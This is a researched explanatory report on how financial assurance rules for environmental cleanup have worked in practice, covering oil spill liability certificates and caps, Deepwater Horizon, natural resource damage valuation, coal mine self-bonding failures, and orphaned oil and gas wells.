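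Finally, the Act required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a collision or grounding could tear the outer hull without releasing the oil. Owners had to retire single-hulled tankers in stages between 1995 and 2015.

### The insurers' refusal in 1994

Most of the world's shipowners buy pollution cover from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers that their members own. A club traditionally reimburses a member only for money already paid out. If the owner goes bankrupt before paying for a spill, the club may owe the victims nothing. A certificate avoids this problem because the guarantor must pay claimants directly, even if the owner has broken the terms of its policy.

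When the Coast Guard proposed its certificate rule in 1991, the clubs refused to act as guarantors. They had long given similar guarantees under an international convention, but the convention's caps were lower and almost impossible to break. They said a court might make a guarantor pay without limit under the American law. The Coast Guard replied in its interim rule, *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), that the Act clearly limited a guarantor's liability to the amount of the guarantee. It rewrote the guarantee forms to make this limit clearer, but the clubs answered that no change to the rule would persuade them.

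The clubs had a near-monopoly on cheap pollution cover, so shipowners warned of a "train wreck" in which no ship could get a certificate and oil imports would stop. In early 1994, a barge spilled oil off San Juan, Puerto Rico, and its owner reportedly had far too little money to pay for the damage (MarineLink's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda*).

The Coast Guard issued the rule on 1 July 1994 and gave most tankers until 28 December to comply. It had heard from surety companies and from two groups that were setting up new insurers, and it expected them to fill the gap. If they did not, the shipowners could end the crisis by voting to let their clubs give the guarantees. The Coast Guard estimated that even in the worst case, the rule would add less than 0.4 cents to the price of a gallon of fuel.

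By December several new guarantors were ready. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994), a notice from one of the clubs that had refused, described them to the club's members. The two main ones, Shoreline and Firstline, each offered guarantees of up to $300 million. Owners had to promise to repay anything Firstline paid out, so its guarantee was not insurance. Both companies also required owners to keep their ordinary club cover, so they took on a narrow risk, mainly that a club would refuse to pay and the owner would be unable to.

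Eighteen months after the deadline, Chris Horrocks, the head of the International Chamber of Shipping, told a congressional hearing that there had been "no train wreck" and, as far as he knew, no disruption to oil supplies. The Coast Guard's worst-case estimate had been $450 million a year, but the actual cost was about $70 million, according to the hearing record (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997).

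Shipping companies still thought the $70 million was a waste. The clubs had an excellent record of paying for spills, and one witness, who had managed the response to more than 100 spills, knew of none where the new guarantors had contributed. For a tanker in a sound club, the certificate probably added little. It mattered more for barges, many of which did not belong to a club. After a barge spill in Rhode Island in January 1996, the guarantor promptly paid for the cleanup and opened an office to handle claims.

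The cost also fell unevenly. OMI Petrolink, a $50 million company that ferried oil ashore from tankers too large for the ports, spent more than $1 million on certificates in 1995. One of its main competitors was large enough to guarantee its own ships and paid no premium.

Prices and terms improved as more guarantors appeared. By 1998 the market leader was SIGCo, which the managers of three clubs had helped set up, including those of the UK P&I Club, which published *US Oil Pollution* (1998). By then, owners of dry cargo ships could get a surety bond for $1,000 a ship. Shoreline later told Brewer, a journalist for Lloyd's List, that it had also moved from a standard price list to assessing each owner individually, which gives owners more reason to run their ships safely.

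The clubs' refusal was therefore poor evidence that nobody could insure the risk. Many shipowners disliked the Act and wanted the United States to join the international convention, so they had a reason to make the certificates look unworkable. The new guarantors could step in quickly, though, partly because the Act limited what each would owe and the clubs were still providing $500 million or more of ordinary cover for each ship. The Coast Guard accepted that no insurer could survive unlimited liability. The insurers that abandoned pollution cover in the 1980s had faced old, slow leaks of unknown size, which are much harder to price than a guarantee of a fixed sum.

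### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig and killing 11 workers. Oil flowed for 87 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) puts the spill at more than 100 million gallons, at least nine times the size of the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

In 2016 BP estimated that the Deepwater Horizon disaster would cost it $61.6 billion, or $44 billion after tax deductions, so tax savings covered more than a quarter of the cost. The Oil Pollution Act did not require any company to guarantee more than $150 million for an offshore spill.

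The largest single agreement was BP's $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states, which Pacific Standard's *The Price of an Oil Spill* breaks down by category. EPA puts natural resource damages at up to $8.8 billion, including money for early restoration and for any harm discovered later. BP also paid $4 billion in a criminal case, according to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The table also includes BP's spending on cleanup and its main settlement with private claimants.

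| What BP paid for | Amount | Did the $75 million cap cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the leak and cleaning up | More than $14 billion | No, cleanup had no cap |
| Main settlement with private claimants | $7.8 billion at first estimate; more in the end | Yes, for lost income and property |
| Economic losses of states and local governments | Up to $5.9 billion | Yes |
| Natural resource damages | Up to $8.8 billion | Yes |
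| Civil penalty under the Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion | No, a separate law |
| Criminal case | $4 billion | No, a separate law |

The three capped categories come to about $22.5 billion, or 300 times the cap. BP had already set up a $20 billion compensation fund under pressure from the Obama administration. In October 2010 it voluntarily gave up the cap, telling the court that it "has chosen to waive" the limit (Claims Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability*, 2010). It would probably have lost the cap anyway, because the government later proved at trial that BP's gross negligence had caused the spill (Department of the Interior's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*). But that ruling came in 2014, and fishermen who had lost their income in 2010 could not have waited four years.

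The waiver was worth so much only because BP was rich. It had made a profit of more than $16 billion in 2009, and it wanted to go on drilling in American waters. The responsible party was a subsidiary, BP Exploration & Production. After *Bestfoods*, a parent company can often avoid liability for a subsidiary's debts, but in this case the parent backed the subsidiary. The public got a meaningful guarantee for this well only after the accident, when the governments asked for security because the settlement allowed BP to pay over many years. Shale Experts, a trade site, reports that two BP parent companies guaranteed the instalments, and that the governments could demand early payment of the penalty and natural resource damages if the main parent became insolvent.

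#### The same spill from a small company

Suppose the well had belonged to a company with $1 billion in assets and $150 million of insurance, drilling without partners. Cleanup and the three capped categories would still have cost about $36.5 billion. The company would have owed about $14.1 billion with the cap and the full $36.5 billion without it. Either way, it could have paid only $1.15 billion, or 3 percent of the total cost.

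At the time, the trust fund could spend at most $1 billion on one spill. That would have raised the total to $2.15 billion, about 6 percent of the bill. Taxpayers and people along the coast would have borne the rest.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, some members of Congress tried to raise or abolish the liability cap, but doing so would have made no difference to a small company that could not have paid even the capped amount. To make such a company more careful, Congress would also have had to raise the amount of financial assurance it required.

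Companies that drill in deep water often share ownership of a well, which offers some protection if one of them becomes insolvent. BP's partner Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, owned a quarter of the well and paid BP $4 billion in 2011 to settle their dispute over the costs. If BP had been insolvent, the government could have pursued Anadarko for much more.

#### The limits now

The Act required the government to raise the caps with inflation at least every three years. For offshore wells, this did not happen for more than two decades. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014), the Interior Department agency in charge, first proposed raising the $75 million cap in February 2014, to $133.65 million. According to the Federal Register's *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability* (2023), the cap has been $167.8 million since May 2023. Liability for cleanup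 costs is still unlimited. The cap for a large double-hulled tanker also rose in 2023, to $2,500 per gross ton, or $250 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. Single-hulled tankers have a higher cap.

The required assurance for offshore wells has not kept pace. In federal waters it starts at $35 million and depends on the largest spill the facility might cause. It reaches its maximum of $150 million at 105,000 barrels, or 4.4 million gallons (Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes*). The Deepwater Horizon spill was more than twenty times that size. The maximum is now lower than the damages cap alone, before any spending on cleanup. (Companies must provide separate security for removing platforms and plugging wells.)

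### The trust fund and its tax

The oil spill tax began in 1990 at 5 cents a barrel and later rose to 9 cents. Congress has repeatedly let it lapse:

- It expired at the end of 1994 and did not return until 2006, by which time the fund had shrunk to $485 million.
- It lapsed again for a few weeks at the start of 2018, as Dawid (2018), in *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted*, describes.
- It expired at the end of 2018 and returned in January 2020.
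- It expired again on 31 December 2025, which the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed a week later.

Congress had not revived the tax by mid-2026, according to The Tax Adviser's *Fuel tax expirations and new refund provisions require IRS guidance*. Oil companies still pay the separate Superfund tax, which is 18 cents a barrel in 2026.

The latest lapse is less urgent than the first. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024 and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than it had recently been spending. It also recovers money from polluters and receives $76 million a year from a Deepwater Horizon penalty. For a very large spill, the limit on what the fund can spend on one incident matters more than the lapse. Congress raised that limit from $1 billion to $1.5 billion in a law for fiscal 2023, with no more than half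 for natural resource damages. If a small company caused another Deepwater Horizon, most of the $9.6 billion would stay in the fund while victims went unpaid, unless Congress changed the law.

Like the Superfund tax on crude oil, the oil spill tax does not make companies more careful. It also misses some of the risk, because the IRS decided in 2011 that crude oil from oil sands was exempt, even though the fund pays to clean up spills of it.

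### Spills before and after 1990

The volume of oil spilled in American waters fell sharply after the Act. The Coast Guard recorded about 8 million gallons in 1985 and again in 1990, but an average of less than 2 million a year from 1991 to 2000. One or two wrecks can account for most of a year's total, so comparisons between single years are unreliable. Deepwater Horizon released more oil than fifty years of spills at the 1990s rate.

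Double hulls and the new certificates do not explain why American spills had already fallen by 1991, when few tankers had double hulls and the certificates were still three years away. A general improvement in shipping does not explain the decline either, because tankers worldwide spilled almost as much oil in the 1990s as in the 1980s, according to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation. Fear of the new liability fits the timing, but so do the tougher inspections that followed the *Exxon Valdez*.

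*Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), a report by a National Research Council committee, attributed the decline to shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them and to stricter inspections by governments and by the oil companies that hired the ships. The committee did not try to measure each cause separately. Inspections can help. Before the Act, *Environmental Pollution* (Epple and Visscher, 1984) had found smaller spills where the Coast Guard did more monitoring.

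The effect of double hulls is easier to measure, because researchers can compare accidents involving ships with and without double hulls in the same waters under the same liability rules. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) found that double hulls reduced the average spill by 62 percent in tanker accidents and 20 percent in barge accidents. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of liability this way, since the liability rules changed for every ship at once. Worldwide tanker spills dropped steeply after 2000, as double hulls spread to countries that had never adopted American liability rules. Liability may well have helped in the early 1990s, but the evidence for the double-hull requirement is much stronger.

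### Losses without a market price

If oil closes a fishery, the fishermen can prove their losses with past sales records. Dead sea otters are much harder to price, because nobody buys or sells them and many of the people who care about them will never visit Alaska. Economists use the term passive-use value, or non-use value, for what people would pay to protect such things apart from any use they make of them.

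The question first came up under Superfund, which also makes polluters pay natural resource damages. The Interior Department's 1986 rules let a polluter pay the lesser of the restoration cost and the resource's lost value, and measured that value by market prices where they existed. A dead seal might be worth only the price of its pelt. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), the D.C. Circuit struck down both rules. It held that Congress had meant restoration to be the normal measure of damages, and that market prices miss much of the value of wildlife. The court also allowed the government to estimate passive-use value by surveying people, a method known as contingent valuation.

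#### The Alaska survey

The decision came less than four months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Alaska hired a team of economists to carry out such a survey. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) describe it in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values Resulting from the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*. In early 1991, interviewers visited 1,043 people across the country, showed them maps and photographs of the damage, and described a plan that would prevent a second such spill over the next ten years by escorting tankers through the sound. They then asked each person whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-off tax. The amount varied between people, from $10 to $120, so the economists could estimate how support fell as the price rose.

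The median household was willing to pay about $31. Multiplying that by some 90 million households gave $2.8 billion. The team considered this estimate cautious because the average was much higher than the median. The federal and state governments had already settled their natural resource claims against Exxon for $900 million in 1991.

The multiplication makes the total very sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the median had been $10 lower, the estimate would have fallen by $900 million, as much as Exxon's settlement.

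#### Whether the answers mean anything

Exxon paid for research that criticized the method. In one study, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, their answers cannot measure the value of a bird. Respondents may have been expressing general support for wildlife, or naming a sum that felt like a decent donation.

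NOAA had to write the damage rules for the Oil Pollution Act, so it asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether such surveys were reliable. The panel reported in January 1993 that they could be a reasonable starting point for a court, but only under strict conditions, including:

- a random sample of the population, preferably with interviews in person
- a yes-or-no vote on a specific programme at a specific price
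- a question about what people would pay to prevent the harm, not what they would accept as compensation for it
- reminders that the money would leave less for other things, and that other unspoiled places exist
- evidence that people would pay more to prevent greater harm
- a cautious choice wherever the design could push the estimate up

The Alaska survey already met many of these conditions, and the researchers who led it had helped develop the methods behind them. But Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, argued that people have no settled value for a distant coastline and make one up during the interview. Hausman went further in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012). He pointed out that people promise more in surveys than they actually pay, and that they demand far more to give something up than they would pay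 to keep it. He also thought the test of whether people pay more to prevent greater harm was too easy to pass. If one group values protecting two lakes together, and other groups value protecting the first alone and then the second once the first is safe, the separate values should add up to the total, but he argued that they usually do not.

Defenders of the surveys replied that the bird study was a poor test. Desvousges and colleagues had questioned shoppers in malls and told them that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 percent of the population, so all three losses may have sounded small. In better surveys, people usually offer more to prevent greater harm. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, concluded that a careful survey is generally more useful than no number at all. Leaving passive-use value out of the damages also sets it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

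Hausman's objections weaken the dollar totals more than the basic finding that people care about places they will never visit. A survey may be precise enough to show that a loss is large, but not to determine whether a company owes $2 billion or $4 billion.

#### From survey values to restoration costs

In 1996 NOAA adopted rules for oil spills that mostly avoid the need to put a dollar value on damaged natural resources. The government first plans how to restore what the oil damaged, then adds projects to make up for what the public loses in the meantime, and charges the polluter for both. Suppose a spill leaves 100 acres of marsh unable to function for six years, a loss of 600 acre-years. If each acre of new marsh will last for 30 years, the polluter has to create 20 acres to replace the loss. Real calculations also discount future years and allow for the time new marsh takes to grow.

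Insurers had reason to prefer this, because the cost of building marshes is easier to predict than the result of a national survey. Richard Hobbie, whose company guaranteed many American barges, told the House committee in June 1996 that the lack of standards for natural resource damages was the greatest uncertainty facing the certificate programme, and might eventually stop insurers from issuing guarantees.

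But restoration can cost less than the public would have paid to avoid the damage. BP's $8.8 billion settlement for natural resources rested on a restoration plan, although the government had also paid for a survey of what households would pay to prevent a similar spill. *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average household would have paid at least $153, or $17.2 billion for the whole country. A second group, who read a shorter list of injuries that left out dolphins, deep-water corals and other wildlife, would have paid $136. People therefore offered more to prevent greater harm, but Hausman could fairly ask whether an extra $17 was enough for the additional injuries.

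If the survey is roughly right, BP's natural resource damages, which were based on restoration, came to about half of what the public lost. A company that expects to pay only that much will skip some precautions that would be worth their cost, unless penalties make up the difference. BP's $5.5 billion civil penalty made up most of the difference, but the government had not calculated it for that purpose.

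## Coal mine bonds and the failure of self-bonding

Surface coal mining always damages the land, whereas an oil company may never have a spill. The mining company blasts away soil and rock to reach the coal, and somebody then has to refill the pit, regrade the slopes and replant them. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, an article in the California Law Review, distinguishes this duty to repair the land from liability for pollution, because the law allows the damage in return for a promise to repair it. The company earns its profit years before it has to pay for the repair, and it may have no money left by then.

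Contracts alone gave landowners little protection. In a well-known Oklahoma case, the Peevyhouses leased half their farm to a coal company, which promised to restore the land and did not. A jury awarded them $5,000. The state's supreme court cut this to $300, the amount by which the mining had lowered the farm's market value.

In 1939 West Virginia began requiring strip miners to post a bond for each acre they mined, and other states copied the requirement. Congress made bonds mandatory nationwide in the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977.

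### No permit without a bond

To get a mining permit, a coal company must submit a plan for restoring the land and post a bond large enough for the regulator to carry out the plan if the company doesn't. In most coal states the regulator is a state agency, which OSMRE supervises. Under Superfund, a company's ability to pay is tested only after the damage, but a coal company that cannot find anyone to back its promise is not supposed to start mining.

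The regulator returns the bond in stages. For a $10 million bond, it can release up to $6 million once the operator has refilled the pit, regraded the land and controlled the drainage. It can release more when new plants are growing. It keeps the rest until the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas.

The Act also bars an operator from getting new permits while it, or a company it controls, has violations it is not fixing. This is a serious threat to a growing company, but it has little force against one that is closing its mines and wants no more permits.

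Bonds can still be too small. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) describes a 2010 review in which OSMRE could not confirm that bonds were adequate in 10 of 23 states. Kentucky's bond calculations, for example, left out the cost of moving equipment to the site. Long-term water pollution is harder to cover. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to cause it, so the first bond includes nothing for treatment. If pollution appears anyway, the regulator has to ask for more money late in the mine's life, when the operator may have little. Utah never received the additional $195,000 it requested in 2014 from an operator that had stopped mining in 2012 and gone bankrupt in 2013.

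### The self-bonding test

The Act lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. OSMRE set the minimum standards in 1983 in *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*. A company must have operated for at least five years and pass one of three tests:

- a credit rating of "A" or higher
- a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, plus certain financial ratios
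- at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, plus the same ratios

The agency's summary, *Self-Bonding Facts*, presents the $10 million and $20 million figures as both required, but under the rule a company can meet either one. One of the ratios, which also appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Title 62*, limits a company's total liabilities to 2.5 times its net worth. A company's self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth.

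Suppose a company has mines worth $3 billion when coal prices are high, and owes $1.5 billion. Its net worth is $1.5 billion, so it qualifies to self-bond up to $375 million. If coal prices fall and the company cuts the value of its mines to $1.8 billion, its net worth drops to $300 million and its liabilities are five times that. It no longer qualifies and has to find $375 million of outside security when sureties have the most reason to refuse.

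The test was also slow to detect trouble because it relied on past financial accounts. A subsidiary could pass on its own figures without disclosing its parent's, even though the parent might later drain the subsidiary's assets to pay other debts. Peabody, then the largest American coal company, backed its self-bonds with a subsidiary whose accounts looked stronger than its own. State regulators often did not know how much a company had self-bonded elsewhere, so they could not easily enforce the rule limiting self-bonds to a quarter of net worth.

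OSMRE had wanted a test that regulators could apply without hiring financial experts. By 2018, its officials were telling GAO that large coal companies had become too complex for such a test.

The companies all depended on the price of coal, so reading each company's accounts more carefully would not have solved the whole problem. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody each borrowed heavily in 2011 to buy other coal companies. When coal prices fell, all three were in financial trouble at the same time.

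### Alpha, Arch and Peabody

In May 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha went bankrupt in August without replacing them. Arch went bankrupt in January 2016 and Peabody in April. OSMRE counted about $2 billion of self-bonds among the three companies.

Federal rules require a company that no longer qualifies for self-bonding to either replace its self-bonds or stop mining and restore the land. Wyoming let Alpha keep mining without a valid bond because a closed mine would earn no money for its cleanup. In exchange, the state received a claim that would rank ahead of most other creditors' claims if Alpha went into liquidation. Regulators made similar deals with the other two companies.

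| Company | Self-bonds | Priority claim that regulators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, in Wyoming | $411 million | $61 million |
| Arch, in Wyoming | $486 million | Up to $75 million |
| Peabody, in several states | More than $1 billion | Up to about $200 million |

Wyoming's two claims covered about 15 percent of what the companies had promised. If Alpha had closed for good, the state would have had to compete with other creditors for the remaining $350 million.

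The companies survived, and as part of their reorganisations they replaced their self-bonds or agreed to replace them. Wyoming received the replacement for Alpha's self-bond about 17 months after ordering it. The timing suggests that self-bonds are weak security because the companies could offer proper guarantees only after bankruptcy had removed much of their debt, not in the months when the public was most likely to need them.

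Arch and Peabody kept most of their mines, though their former creditors now owned most of the shares. Alpha's lenders took its best mines, including two in Wyoming, through a new company, Contura. A smaller successor to Alpha kept many of the weaker Appalachian mines. Insurance Journal's *West Virginia, Alpha Natural Reach $300M Mine Cleanup Deal* (2016) reports that West Virginia negotiated separately over those mines. Alpha's existing surety bonds in the state stayed in place, and the company agreed to add $39 million in cash or letters of credit and to spend $109 million on cleanup over ten years.

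Contura soon passed the Wyoming mines to Blackjewel, which went bankrupt in July 2019 and shut them without warning. But Wyoming had not yet transferred the permits, so Contura was still responsible for the land, and this time surety bonds backed the obligation. Contura paid another company $90 million to take over the mines.

### Should strong companies have to pay for a bond?

The industry defends self-bonding by arguing that a large, solvent company will almost certainly restore its own land, so a surety's premium buys the public very little and any collateral the surety demands ties up money the company could invest. OSMRE took this argument seriously enough that a proposal, OSMRE (1986), considered letting regulators take into account a mine's sales contracts and how stable its customers were, and raising the limit on self-bonds for companies that could show they would stay in business.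 The limit stayed, but a 1988 rule, *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations*, allowed a third party to guarantee a self-bond.

Three of the country's largest coal companies went bankrupt, and the public does not seem to have paid for any of the cleanup that their self-bonds covered. But that outcome depended on lenders wanting to keep the mines open, and they might not have wanted to if coal prices had stayed low.

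The savings from self-bonding were also modest. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'* puts all self-bonds in mid-2016 at $3.86 billion. At the rates Tawil found for surety bonds in the 1980s and 1990s, replacing them all would have cost between $14 million and $135 million a year, or at most about 19 cents for each ton of coal mined in the United States in 2016. Weak companies would probably have paid higher rates by 2016, but the argument for self-bonding applied only to strong ones, which can get surety bonds cheaply and so lose little if regulators require them.

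By 2017, according to GAO, regulators held $10.2 billion of assurance for coal mines. Surety bonds made up 76 percent, cash and other collateral 12 percent, and self-bonds the remaining 12 percent, or $1.2 billion. More than a third of the self-bonded amount was in Wyoming. GAO asked Congress to abolish self-bonds. In February 2026, GAO reported that a 2024 bill to do so had died in committee and that it had found no such bill in the current Congress. OSMRE advised states in August 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds but withdrew the advice in 2017. States can still refuse self-bonds, as Virginia does.

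Virginia's older self-bonds are still a problem. *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, a paper by the advocacy group Virginia Conservation Network, links $190 million of cleanup liability to the self-bonds of one company, A&G Coal. GAO counted only $25 million of self-bonds in the whole state in 2017, so the bonds, which were unsecured, may also have been far too small.

#### What the public has paid

Between July 2007 and June 2016, coal operators forfeited more than 450 bonds and other assurances. Outside states' pooled schemes, the money was enough to restore the land in about 52 percent of cases and too little in 22 percent. In the rest, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough. GAO did not add up the shortfalls, so the total cost to the public is unclear. Between 2012 and 2017, OSMRE gave states only about $2.8 million towards such sites, using fines on mine operators.

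The bill for mines abandoned before the 1977 Act is far larger. By 2017 the government had spent about $3.9 billion on them, partly from a fee on coal production, and at least $10.2 billion of work remained. In 2021 Congress added about $11.3 billion of taxpayers' money. Bonds alone do not explain the difference, because many states required little or no restoration when those mines operated. Still, even badly calculated bonds seem to have left the public with a much smaller bill than having no national rule did.

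### West Virginia's bond pool

The 1977 Act also lets states run bond pools. An operator posts a bond that may be well below the cost of restoring its mine and pays a fee, usually per ton of coal produced, into a common fund. If the operator defaults, the fund makes up the difference. Six states had pools or similar schemes in 2017.

West Virginia's pool has been short of money for most of its history, and an investigation by Mountain State Spotlight and ProPublica, republished by Brewminate, found that it was inadequate from the start. West Virginia University's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024) reports that the state's bonds and funds total $1.1 billion, while restoring every mine under bond would cost an estimated $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion. The state would face the full gap only if every operator defaulted, but coal companies tend to fail together. Five companies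 that had gone through bankruptcy held more than $500 million of the bonds.

Most of the $1.1 billion is in bonds, each of which can pay only for its own site. On 30 September 2025, the pool itself had $16.0 million for restoring land and $207.9 million in a trust for treating water, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (2026). If all five companies defaulted and their bonds covered a third of their cleanup costs, roughly the state average, the pool would owe about $1 billion, more than four times what it held on that date.

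Most of the pool's income comes from a tax on coal, so that income falls as mines close, which is when the pool has the most sites to restore. Some companies do not pay the tax even while they are mining. AP's *West Virginia audit* (2021) reports that 70 companies owed the pool $5.3 million and that the state had no known plan if the pool ran out of money. Like the Superfund and oil spill taxes, the coal tax gives companies no reason to be more careful.

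The state could ask for larger bonds, but the West Virginia Legislature has found that this would cause operators "undue financial hardships" and that private bonds may be hard to get on reasonable terms. Wyoming faced the same difficulty with Alpha in 2015. The best time to demand full security is while companies are profitable, even though it seems least necessary then.

Surety bonds are also risky, because sureties sometimes fail. One company, Indemnity National, had issued 66.9 percent of West Virginia's surety bonds by 2024, according to West Virginia University. If the total was close to the $802 million that GAO recorded in 2017, Indemnity National had promised more than $500 million. In Alabama, a surety that had guaranteed $760,000 for four mines became insolvent, and the state had collected only $127,000 by May 2017.

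### Mines that stop but never close

A bond can guarantee money for a cleanup without making the cleanup happen soon. An operator with a $10 million bond might pay a surety 2 percent a year, or $200,000. Borrowing $10 million at 6 percent to do the work now would cost $600,000 a year in interest. The operator therefore saves $400,000 for every year the regulator lets it wait.

ABC News' *Hundreds of mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 56 percent of the country's 5,247 coal permits have had no production since 2000. Some of those sites are well on the way to restoration, but hundreds are not. Ward's *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (2026) reports that regulators in Appalachia have neither forced the owners to act nor proposed a systematic remedy.

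The longer restoration is delayed, the more likely an operator is to go bankrupt before finishing it, according to GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety*. OSMRE does not track how long idle mines take to complete their restoration, so it cannot easily tell which ones to worry about. It also has fewer people to find out, since its staff fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation*, published in October 2026.

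## Oil and gas wells on land: small bonds and orphaned wells

A coal mine's bond should at least match the estimated cost of restoring that mine, but bonds for oil and gas wells on land are usually flat sums that bear little relation to the cost of plugging the wells and restoring the land. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it with cement, so that oil, gas and salty water cannot leak out, and restore the surrounding land. If the operator disappears or goes bankrupt first, the well is orphaned, and the government has to plug it or leave it open.

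The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases federal land to oil companies, set its minimum bonds in the 1950s and 1960s. It did not adjust them for inflation until 2024, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025). Until then, an operator had to post at least $10,000 for one lease, or $25,000 for all its leases in a state. Plugging a well and restoring the site costs about $71,000 on average. For a company with 100 wells on federal land in Wyoming, that would have come to about $7.1 million, and the minimum bond would have covered $25,000, or $250 a well.

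State rules are often no better. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and found that the bonds in 11 were too small to plug an average orphaned well.

Nobody knows exactly how many orphaned wells there are. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) estimates that the United States has 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells, though some still have an owner who could pay. States expect the number of orphaned wells to reach at least the hundreds of thousands, according to the news outlet Capital & Main. It also reports, based on state data, that plugging and cleaning up the wells in the states' ageing oil fields would cost $151.3 billion if operators left all the work to the government.

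Congress provided $4.7 billion for orphaned wells in its 2021 infrastructure law, almost all of it for wells on state and private land (Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026)). At $71,000 per well, that would pay to plug about 66,000 wells.

### How wells reach owners who cannot plug them

A well earns less as it ages, but it costs as much to plug. Suppose an old well will earn another $30,000 before it runs dry. A large company that expects to pay $71,000 to plug it would be $41,000 better off without it. But the well is worth $30,000 to a small company that will be bankrupt by then, because that company won't pay to plug it. If the small company buys the well for $10,000, the seller gains $51,000 and the buyer gains $20,000. Their combined gain equals the $71,000 plugging cost, which now falls on the public.

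Such a sale can also make economic sense, because small companies often have lower running costs and can keep a weak well profitable for longer. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) examines both explanations using records of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. About 8 percent of wells changed operators in a typical year. Low-revenue wells changed hands more often, and usually went to a smaller company.

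Wells that had been sold went on to produce about as much as other wells. But once they stopped producing, they were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after the sale. The gap was largest, at about 13 points, between wells that one small company had sold to another and wells that a large company had kept. Some of the gap may reflect differences in the wells, since companies may be most eager to sell the ones that will be hardest to plug.

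In *Too Liable To Regulate*, Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) describe Diversified Energy, a company that bought a great many old wells. It owned about 68,000 when they collected their data, roughly a quarter of them from major producers such as Chevron and EQT. Its average active well produced the equivalent of 711 barrels of oil, compared with 103,645 for the 25 largest American producers. From 2021 to 2023, some 23,000 of the company's wells yielded no gas. Plugging all its wells would cost $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, more than three times its 2023 revenue of $1.05 billion. Diversified can spread the plugging over decades, but its wells will earn less and less over that time.

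Regulators are reluctant to push such a company, because if it fails they become responsible for its wells. In 2021 Pennsylvania agreed to let Diversified plug only 50 abandoned wells a year in the state. Macey and colleagues estimate that at this pace the company would need about 740 years to deal with its wells there. They argue for bonds that cover the full cost of cleanup. That would suit new wells, but Diversified's stock market value was only $1.14 billion, so demanding full bonds from the company now might cause the bankruptcy regulators fear.

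### The Texas bonding law

The best evidence that financial assurance changes how firms behave comes from Texas. Before 2001, Texas operators could easily avoid posting a bond. House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001) explains that an operator with an acceptable environmental record could pay $100 a year instead. Others could pay 3 percent of the bond amount each year or give the state a claim on their equipment. The state had more than 16,000 abandoned wells to clean up, at a cost of $4,000 to $5,000 each.

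The legislature closed most of these routes in 2001. From March 2002, operators generally needed a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit. They could post $2 for each foot of a well's depth, or a single bond for all their wells:

- $25,000 for up to 10 wells
- $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells
- $250,000 for 100 wells or more

Some exceptions remained, according to the House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003). An operator with a clean record could pay $1,000 a year if it could not get a bond at a reasonable price, and others could pay 12.5 percent of the bond amount.

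At 2001 prices, $25,000 would plug five or six wells, so the bond covered the full cost of plugging for the smallest operators. A company with 1,000 wells had to guarantee only $250 a well, as in the Wyoming example.

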